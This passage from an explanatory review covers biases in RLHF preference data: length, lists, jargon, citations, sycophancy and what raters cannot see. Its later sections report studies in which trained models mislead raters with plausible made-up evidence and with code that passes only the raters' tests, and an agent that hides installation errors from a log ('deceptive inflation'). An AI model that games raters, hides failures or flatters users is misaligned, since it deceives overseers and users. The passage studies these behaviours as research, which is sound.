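Each $z$ is a normalised difference between the responses, in length or in the number of headers, lists or bold phrases. Each $\gamma$ measures how strongly votes follow that difference. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length, so 520 tokens against 500 hardly counts, while 40 against 20 counts a lot. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

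Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. If length is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, a response with a one-unit length advantage over an equally strong model's response would win about 56% of votes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a coefficient of 0.334, or about 58% of votes, among models that can search the web. The coefficient fell to 0.156, or about 54% of votes, when users only wanted to look up a fact. Users therefore seem to want length mainly where there is more to say, which is some evidence that they are rewarding content. Hosking and colleagues likewise found that scores rose with length until responses became repetitive.

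To separate length from content, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Preference models, which include reward models and language models used as judges, chose the wordier response about 60% of the time and often disagreed with the human majority.

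Even this test didn't hold the content entirely constant. In one sample pair, the short response says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The wordy one also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. Someone who prefers it may want those details. Nobody has cleanly measured how much of the preference for longer responses comes from the extra information in them.

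A reward model can learn the preference for length without learning what made the longer responses better. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with RLHF on three datasets. On WebGPT, a dataset of human choices between long answers to questions, the average response grew from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the increase in reward remained, and the rest came from longer responses. On a dataset of synthetic conversations, 27% of the increase remained, and on technical questions from Stack Exchange, 53% did.

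Another experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the original model in 56% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the learned reward beat it in 58%. On the synthetic conversations, the policy trained on the length formula did slightly better, with 64% compared to 63%.

Language models simulating human raters made these comparisons, and they may favour length. But length can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the original model won only 48% of comparisons, although those responses were longer than the length-trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its responses by making them more descriptive.

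Length also accounted for much of what the reward model could predict. On WebGPT, the model matched people's choices 61.5% of the time. Balancing the training data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones reduced this to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

### Formatting and jargon

On Arena, formatting mattered much less than length. When LMSYS controlled for length in its regression, the coefficients were 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Without that control, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer responses.

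Bharadwaj and colleagues found a stronger effect. In 2,500 pairs from the training data of a popular family of reward models, the response with a list was preferred 65.5% of the time when the other response had none. In the matched pairs, preference models chose the response with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often as the reward models did.

Raters' preference for lists may not be a bias. The prompts were short questions from Chatbot Arena, and a numbered list of the benefits of exercise is easier to scan than a sentence with the same benefits. If ease of reading is part of usefulness, raters were right to prefer the list. The preference does harm when a policy learns to use lists everywhere, including for an argument whose steps depend on each other. The instructions also told participants to pay close attention to formatting, which may have made it affect ratings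 more than usual.

Jargon more clearly raises ratings without improving the response, but its effect on people is small. In the training data, responses with more technical language beat those without it 54.4% of the time. In the matched pairs, one response replaced plain statements such as "exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" with phrases such as "hemodynamic homeostasis". Reward models ranked more than half of these pairs differently from the human majority, mainly because they rated jargon far more highly than people did.

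Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between complex language and quality scores. However, when they checked the responses themselves, they found factual errors in 18.6% of those written in complex language and 25.0% of those written in simple language. The difference is only about four responses, but it gives no reason to think the complex ones lacked substance.

The matched pairs also show how a reward model can become biased towards a harmless writing habit. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user (covered in the next section). On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. People asked to explain their choice in writing slightly disliked the features, if anything.

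In ordinary training data, raters may prefer an answer that uses technical vocabulary because its content is better. The reward model can then learn to score answers higher for technical vocabulary even when their content is no better. This can happen even if no rater ever preferred an answer for its vocabulary.

These features also tend to occur together, so discouraging one can encourage another. When Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) penalised length while training a small Llama model, its responses became shorter but also overconfident and less accurate.

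### Citations

Citations should help a reader check a claim, but they can also make a response look well researched to someone who never opens them. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken links.

Search Arena, a section of Chatbot Arena for models with web search, collected over 12,000 votes in seven weeks of 2025. Miroyan and colleagues found that responses with more citations tended to win. An advantage of one standard deviation in citations corresponded to about 55% of votes (coefficient 0.209).

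An analysis of about 800 conversations used a language model to split responses into claims and check whether the cited page supported each one. The number of supported claims had a coefficient of 0.29, close to the 0.27 for the number of claims with irrelevant citations. The number of claims that the cited page contradicted had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence users, but they describe their analysis as purely correlational, and other explanations also fit the numbers. A response that makes more claims can include more citations, both relevant and irrelevant, and users may have liked the claims. The "irrelevant" category also included sources on a related subject and claims that went slightly beyond what the source contained. A direct test would show people the same response with good citations, with irrelevant ones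 and with none.

Users did take some account of which sources a response cited and why. They slightly disfavoured responses that cited Wikipedia, perhaps because its articles are often too broad for the question or too out of date to cover recent news. Models that reason before answering cited fewer sources than comparable models, yet the top three models were all reasoning models, with win rates above 60%.

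The researchers also entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the general chat arena, with and without web search, and switched off its citations there so that they couldn't sway votes. The two versions did about equally well overall, but users preferred the one with search for factual questions. Since they saw no citations, they were evidently responding to better information.

### How style changes a public ranking

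Once LMSYS had estimated the effect of style, it could rank models by the strength that remained. This changed some positions considerably in August 2024:

| Model | No control | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
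| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini surprised observers by ranking near much larger models on ChatBotArena. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, attributes the model's success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly to its many lists and line breaks and partly to Claude refusing too many requests. Controlling for length and formatting accounts for the lists and line breaks but not for Claude's refusals.

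The controlled ranking isn't a ranking by quality either. LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The regression may attribute that improvement to length, which would rank a model too low if its responses were long because it explained things well. Grok-2-mini's fall shows that its position depended heavily on votes that correlated with style, but some of those votes may have gone to better answers.

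In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone, using a language model to classify responses on a scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena reports that very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures do not control for which model wrote each response or how long it was. In the full regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, though the comparison is rough because a rare tone can get a small coefficient even if its effect is large. The number of emojis made almost no difference.

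Very negative responses also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The organisers think this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for an insulting reply.

#### The Llama 4 entry

Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on the LMArena leaderboard, where it took second place behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled responses they had seen on the leaderboard.

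LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the site. AiNews reported that this version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta described its Llama 4 benchmark entry as "optimized for conversationality". Despite its harsh title, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta left it unclear that the result didn't apply to the model people could download.

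The episode is good evidence that tuning a model for votes can move it far up the ranking, but weaker evidence that voters were mistaken, because the tuned version may also have been better at conversation. The experimental model dropped when LMArena controlled for tone and formatting, so style probably explains part of its success. Emojis, its most conspicuous feature, probably explain little of it, given their coefficient.

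#### The organisers and their critics

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some companies could raise their scores on Chatbot Arena by testing several variants privately and publishing only the best result. One company tested 27. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Real variants differ, so publishing only the best result also favours whichever style voters like most.

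In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the critics and promised improvements, but disputed several facts. For example, it put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9%, where the paper had 8.8%. That correction is relevant to who benefits from the system, but not to the statistical problem with publishing only the best of many scores.

LMArena updated its policy in September 2025. The leaderboard now includes only generally available models, and the organisers record changes to their methods in a public log. The limit on which models can appear should keep out a special entry like Meta's, but a company can still tune the model it releases to win votes.

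## Do people rate a response higher because it agrees with them?

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with, validates or flatters a user in cases that call for correction or qualification. A common explanation is that chatbots learn this from human raters. On this account, when a user says something false, raters prefer a response that agrees to one that corrects the user. The reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the policy then learns to agree. OpenAI gave a version of this explanation in 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that research papers often repeat the explanation without testing it.

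The explanation assumes that people rate a response higher because it agrees with them. Researchers can check this in existing data, and it isn't obviously true. Agreement with the user was one of the five features in Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, and on average people slightly disliked those features.

Much of the evidence for the claim comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat. The assistants praised a poem, an argument or a maths solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Those models are long out of date, but Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, still found high rates of a related behaviour in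 models from 2025, including GPT-5. Developers had trained all five earlier assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues then examined that feedback.

### Matching the user's views

They sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or better written. The researchers then predicted people's choices from these comparisons with a Bayesian logistic regression:

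$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have it equally. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters favour the feature when everything else is equal. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a weighted sum of the features in place of the difference in rewards. The analysis started from the assumption that each weight was close to zero, so finding any effect required evidence from the data.

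The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it hadn't seen, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Each feature had a small effect on its own, with the strongest raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest features. It remained so when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or hid one of the other features, although an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some of those checks. Raters also favored truthful responses.

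This result has two limitations. The researchers asked GPT-4 separately about views the user stated and views the user implied, but reported a combined effect because the two overlapped heavily. Combining them may overstate the effect's rank against single features. The questions were also very broad. If a vegetarian asks for a recipe, a meatless one matches their preferences better and is also the better response. An applicant who asks whether a cover letter is ready presumably hopes that it is, so praising the letter would count as a match too. The regression gives both kinds of match the same weight.

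The regression also doesn't show what happens when agreement and truth conflict. A response that endorses a user's false belief gains the weight for matching the user but loses the weight for truthfulness. If the two weights were equal, they would cancel and raters would split evenly.

### A convincing falsehood against a correction

Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict directly, using 266 misconceptions. About half came from an existing benchmark and a podcast about health fads. The researchers generated the rest with GPT-4 and one of them checked its suggestions, though they warn that a few may be true. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty according to the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one being true. For example, "Sound can travel through a vacuum" is at the easiest level, and "There is no gravity on the International Space Station" is near the hardest.

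In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared three kinds of response: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and an endorsement of the mistake. To make the endorsements persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that an Anthropic reward model scored highest. The explained corrections apparently weren't selected this way, so the comparison favoured the endorsements.

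The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that may reflect a preference for a developed answer over a curt one. The endorsement usually lost to an explained correction, although it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

The researchers also showed each pair of endorsement and explained correction to five crowdworkers. Most preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers weren't allowed to look anything up, because the researchers wanted to know how well people judge subjects they aren't expert in.

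None of these crowdworkers had stated the misconception, so nobody was flattering them. Some probably believed it already, and others may have had no opinion before reading a persuasive argument for it. The experiment therefore shows that people sometimes choose a response that agrees with a false claim, but not that they choose it because it agrees with them.

### When the user deserves agreement

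*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) deals with the vegetarian problem by counting agreement as a fault only when the user's claim doesn't warrant it. The team at Meta sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. They kept the 41,783 examples in which the user made at least one claim.

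A language model then graded each response on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. It also labelled each claim with a category such as valid, invalid, contested, or unverifiable because it concerned a personal experience. The grader marked a response as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and as inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenged a valid claim.

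The net gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last three columns are calculated from the researchers' percentages and exclude tied pairs.

| Dataset | Net gap, in points | Equally agreeable | More agreeable response wins | Wins when it alone agrees inappropriately | Wins when it alone pushes back inappropriately |
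|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 40% | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 52% | 59% | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 70% | 52% | 50% | 39% |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset, which limits how much a reward model can learn about agreement from any of them. When the responses differed, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers and Arena's visitors favoured the more agreeable one to about the same degree, while Community Alignment's raters hardly favoured it.

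In the HH-RLHF pairs where only one response agreed inappropriately, people chose that response 58% of the time, whereas raters who valued correction would have chosen it less than half the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the evidence weakens the simple story that raters generally reward flattery. They note that preferred responses were only slightly more likely to agree inappropriately, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. But those gaps are small partly because in at least 80% of pairs, either both responses agreed inappropriately or neither did.

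The last column suggests a more innocent reason for favouring agreement. People disliked responses that wrongly contradicted them, and in Chatbot Arena they rejected about three-quarters of such responses. Someone who has often seen a chatbot dispute a correct statement has a good reason to favour agreement. A reward model trained on those choices could still learn to favour agreement in general, including with false claims.

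The percentages also reflect other differences between the responses. An agreeable response may win because it is longer, clearer or written by a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues controlled for many such qualities but didn't consider whether the user deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues considered that question but didn't control for the other qualities. An analysis that did both would be more informative.

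### Which claims, and which raters

The net gaps vary a great deal with the kind of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about a matter of fact | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF's raters behaved roughly as a developer would hope, favouring agreement much more when the user was right. Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured agreement more when the user was wrong, and most strongly on unsound moral and interpersonal claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported only cells with more than 100 comparisons. A cell near that minimum has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so the +23.4 is probably real, while the +3.4 and −2.3 may not differ from zero.

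As the consequences of the user's claim became more serious, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena users who made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

The instructions may explain some of this. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful response. Arena lets visitors vote for whichever response they like. Community Alignment's organisers wanted to study how values differ and had annotators choose among four responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may express personal preferences, while Community Alignment annotators may think more deliberately about values.

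That is plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways too. Moral or interpersonal claims appear in 30% of Community Alignment examples but only 13% of HH-RLHF examples. Arena usually compares two different models, so some agreeable responses win votes because they come from the better model. Community Alignment's small gap doesn't seem to be due to language, since the gap was 0.7 points in English alone. Isolating the effect of the instructions would require showing the same responses to similar people and varying only the question they are asked.

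Some opposing preferences also cancel out in Community Alignment's near-zero average. Among its US annotators, the gap was +10.1 points on false factual claims, so they too leaned towards responses that went along with an error. The gap was −14.2 points on contested claims that users made about themselves. The exact figures are uncertain because each is based on only a few hundred comparisons, and every choice among four responses supplies three of them.

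#### How far to trust the grader

All these results depend on a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to label which response is more agreeable. Its labels matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded many of the same pairs.

People preferred the more agreeable response on average in every dataset with all three graders, but the size of the preference varied by grader. With Claude as the grader, the gap fell to 7.1 points in HH-RLHF and rose to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena, making Chatbot Arena's gap the larger of the two. On individual pairs, any two graders gave the same verdict only 54% to 61% of the time, counting a tie as a possible verdict. The default grader marked 42% of responses as inappropriate agreement, compared with 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

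The direction of the overall preference is therefore more certain than its size. Random grading errors would tend to make raters look more indifferent than they were, so the true preference could be somewhat stronger than the table shows. Errors that the graders share, such as mistaking friendliness for agreement, could bias the result in either direction.

### Sparing the user's feelings

People often ask chatbots for advice without stating a belief that anyone could check. Cheng and colleagues use the term "social sycophancy" for responses that protect the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image of themselves that people want others to accept. They measured three forms of it in preference data: validating the user's feelings or perspective, avoiding direct guidance, and accepting the user's framing of the problem without questioning it.

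GPT-4o looked for these in pairs of responses to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets, and in a random sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

| | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

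The differences in validation and indirectness were statistically significant, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. But the effects are small, and the analysis didn't separate deserved from undeserved validation. Someone who has just lost a parent, for example, may need to hear that their feelings make sense. Of these behaviours, accepting the user's framing is the closest to leaving a mistake uncorrected, and raters showed no preference for it. One of the three advice datasets, UltraFeedback, also contains ratings by a language model, so the results from these datasets don't reflect only human preferences.

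The preference for indirectness seems to conflict with Hosking and colleagues' finding that cautious responses got the lowest scores, but both could hold if the preference depends on the question. People want a confident answer when they ask how to choose a mattress, but may welcome a vague one when they ask whether they treated their sister badly. If so, a reward model has to learn when people like hedging, and it could end up rewarding confident answers about facts and evasive answers about people's conduct.

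### Two reasons to favour agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons why raters might favour a response that agrees with a false belief. First, agreement may feel supportive or spare the user embarrassment, which can sway even a rater who doesn't share the belief. For example, a rater with no opinion of a user's cover letter may choose the kinder reply about it. Second, the rater may share the mistake. A rater who thinks there is no gravity on the Space Station will believe the response that agrees is correct and choose it in good faith.

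Raters may score a response higher for agreeing with them because they find agreement pleasant, or because they hold a mistaken belief and sincerely think the response is correct. The mistaken judgments would remain even if raters were indifferent to tone. Existing datasets can't easily separate the two causes because they seldom record what the rater believed before reading the responses.

Based on the second reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic reward models than people who rate answers to somebody else's. Someone who sincerely states a false belief in a prompt always holds that belief, while an independent rater is only as likely to hold it as people in general.

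Suppose that people who hold a mistaken belief choose a response that agrees with it over one that corrects it 70% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time. If one person in five holds the belief, independent raters will choose the agreeing response 38% of the time, and a reward model trained on their ratings will learn to favour the correction. If the raters are instead the people who wrote the prompts, and they all hold the belief, they will choose the agreeing response 70% of the time, and the reward model will learn to favour agreement.

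Nobody has tested the conjecture. It matters in practice because Anthropic's crowdworkers rated replies to their own prompts, while OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT mostly rated replies to other people's. Comparing the two projects wouldn't settle the question, because they also differed in their instructions, models and raters. Paid crowdworkers may also invent an opinion to start a conversation, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe HH-RLHF's workers as playing the part of users. A fair test would ask the person who wrote each prompt and a stranger what they believe, then have both rate the same pair of responses.

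The conjecture also doesn't explain why Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers, who were judging other people's misconceptions, still chose some of the falsehoods. Independent raters would be less likely to share a rare mistake but would offer little protection against one that most people make.

### How much the ratings explain

Even a clear preference for agreement wouldn't prove that ratings made models sycophantic. Yang and colleagues tested three families of small open models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was there before any preference training. Preference training raised it in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. They add that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, but the one used for Claude 2 didn't.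 So even when ratings don't cause sycophancy, they can contribute to it by failing to correct it.

The preference data support the claim that raters put some pressure on models to agree in certain cases, but not the broader claim that raters teach models to flatter. This pressure was strong when Arena's visitors judged replies to dubious moral claims, weaker when Anthropic's crowdworkers did, and close to absent in Community Alignment as a whole. Its size depends on the claim, the raters and probably the question they are asked. A developer can't tell whether a new set of ratings rewards flattery without checking the cases in which the user is wrong.

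## What can a rater not see when giving the rating?

A rater who is indifferent to flattery can still choose the worse response because they lack information. In the cover-letter example, a careful rater can spot the wrong company name but can't know whether the applicant will get an interview. Raters miss errors because they don't have time to find them, and they can't see a response's consequences, which haven't happened yet.

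### Errors that take too long to find

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to find. It compared people's verdicts with known correct answers on two tasks, before and after RLHF.

One task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two answers per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an answer and argued for it. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage. The correct answers came from panels of three to five people who had no time limit.

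The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on particular inputs and checks the output. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Raters had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

The raters were 35 experienced readers hired on a freelancing site and 10 students who knew Python. The researchers had dropped people who did badly or were careless in a trial round, and they paid more for correct verdicts.

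They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for the programs. For the questions they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated how the students checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

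| | QuALITY, reward from verdicts on arguments | QuALITY, reward from Arena votes | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. Wen and colleagues summarise the last row as increases of 24% and 18%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved wrong answers 50% to 62% more often than before training.

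Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes on the trained model's output, even though they spent at least as long checking it. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

#### How the wrong answers changed

Before training, the question-answering model's arguments for its wrong answers were often bad. An argument might support one answer at the start and the other at the end, or include made-up evidence unrelated to the question. After training, the arguments still included made-up evidence, but it was more plausible. One argument for a wrong answer about academic publishing included made-up statistics, which the rater cited as the reason for agreeing. Other arguments quoted the passage selectively or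 contained a mistake about cause and effect that was easy to miss.

Training also changed the model's incorrect programs, which had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters found them harder to read, so they relied on tests instead. The programs also had fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the rater's first test.

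Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", because nobody intended to reward the models for misleading people. The reward favoured answers that looked right, and the models could earn it by making wrong answers look better.

#### How much the experiment shows

Before any RLHF, the question-answering raters were wrong on more than 40% of questions. Each question had two answers to choose from, so guessing would have been wrong on 50%. The raters had no time to read the passage, so they must have relied heavily on the argument. More time would presumably have helped, but Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have taken even less.

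The scoring may also exaggerate how many people the model misled. Raters gave their confidence in the model's answer, and the researchers counted 50% ("unsure") as a rejection. So if a rater went from unsure about a wrong answer to mildly persuaded by it, that would count as a new false positive. The false-positive rates also come from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, apparently about 100 per set-up, so each increase has a margin of error of around 13 percentage points.

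It is also unclear whether the question-answering model saw the passage during training. The paper's summary of the training data lists only the question and the answer options as the model's input, but some of the model's arguments quote the passage, which suggests that it did see it. If it didn't, it had little chance of learning to answer better and could improve almost only by arguing more persuasively. A model that can raise its reward by answering correctly might rely less on persuasion.

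The programming result avoids this problem, but no human ratings went into its reward. The two-test rule still agreed with the students' verdicts almost as closely as the students agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). So the experiment is good evidence about what happens when a reward depends only on what raters check, but less direct evidence about reward models learned from ratings.

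As a control, the researchers trained the models on actual correctness. The models became more accurate, and false positives rose much less. On the programming task, raters also became better calibrated. On the questions, part of the improvement came from arguments so unconvincing that raters answered "unsure", which counted as a rejection.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two tasks, collected only yes-or-no verdicts, and used raters of roughly the same skill level. The models are also from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. A stronger model will make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but the remaining mistakes could well be harder for raters to find in ten minutes without help.

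### Rewarding the appearance of success

Raters cannot see some errors, however long they look. When a chatbot searches the web or runs commands on a computer, the user often sees only its final report. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF would learn from people in that position.

They keep the Bradley-Terry formula but change what goes into it. A rater who sees everything compares the true value $G$ of two outcomes. A rater who sees only an observation $o$, such as a log file, has to guess what happened, and compares the values they expect given what they saw:

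$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid o_A] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid o_B]\big)$$

The rater's expectation depends on their own beliefs, which may be wrong. A standard reward model has no access to those beliefs and treats the choices as though the rater had seen everything, so it learns how good each outcome looks to the rater.

In one of their examples, an agent must install graphics drivers and then CUDA, which needs them. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, which logs any error, or add a command that discards error messages. The values below are theirs, with the extra penalty for a hidden error set at 1. Suppose also that a rater who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried to install CUDA.

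| What happened after the drivers were installed | True value | What the log shows | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | −4 | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Drivers installed | 0.4 |
| Agent stopped without trying | 1 | Drivers installed | 0.4 |

The last two outcomes produce the same log, so the rater has to value them equally, at $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.4$. When comparing a logged failure with a hidden one, the rater prefers the hidden one about 99% of the time, although it is the worse outcome.

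If the installation succeeds half the time, logging errors is worth $(11 - 4)/2 = 3.5$ on average, and the rater values it correctly. Hiding them is worth $(11 - 5)/2 = 3$, but the rater values it at $(11 + 0.4)/2 = 5.7$. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation": the policy raises its learned reward by making the rater overestimate it more.

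A more suspicious rater would help here, but only if they believed that a log showing no errors had more than a five-in-six chance of coming from a run that failed. Logging errors would then score better than hiding them.

A rater's suspicion can also make the agent's behaviour worse. Suppose that the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The best policy is to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, but this leaves a silent log, which the rater values at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors logged is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail, because the rater can see from the logged errors that the agent hid nothing. This is "overjustification", where the policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated.

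Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that is best by the learned reward but not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. These faults are measured against a truly best policy that doesn't score highest on the learned reward.

The proof shows that an incentive exists, but not how often real training follows it. It assumes unlimited data and a single rater whose beliefs don't change. A real rater might notice that CUDA is often missing and become more suspicious. In the extreme case, a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved would give ratings that matched the policy's true value on average, even without looking at the log. Few raters know nearly that much about a model that is still changing in training.

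Training can in principle correct for what the rater couldn't see. In simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the training process the rater's exact beliefs, and it found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had not. But a developer would have to know those beliefs, and even then the rater's choices may fit several accounts of what the rater wants, including some that favour hiding errors.

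The APPS experiment is similar, but the rater relies on a few tests instead of the log. A wrong program that passes those tests looks the same to the rater as a correct one, so both get the same reward.

### Consequences that come later

Advice has effects that even a careful reader with unlimited time can't see in the text. The best-known evidence that people rate advice highly when its effects are bad comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which measured how often models side with the user and how this affects people.

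They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three kinds of prompt. The models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans" on average. That figure seems to be an average of three gaps in percentage points:

- On 3,027 requests for advice, the models' rate of affirming the user's action was 48 points above the human rate of 39%.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models affirmed the user 51% of the time. The human rate was 0%, because the researchers chose posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
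- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the rate was 47%.

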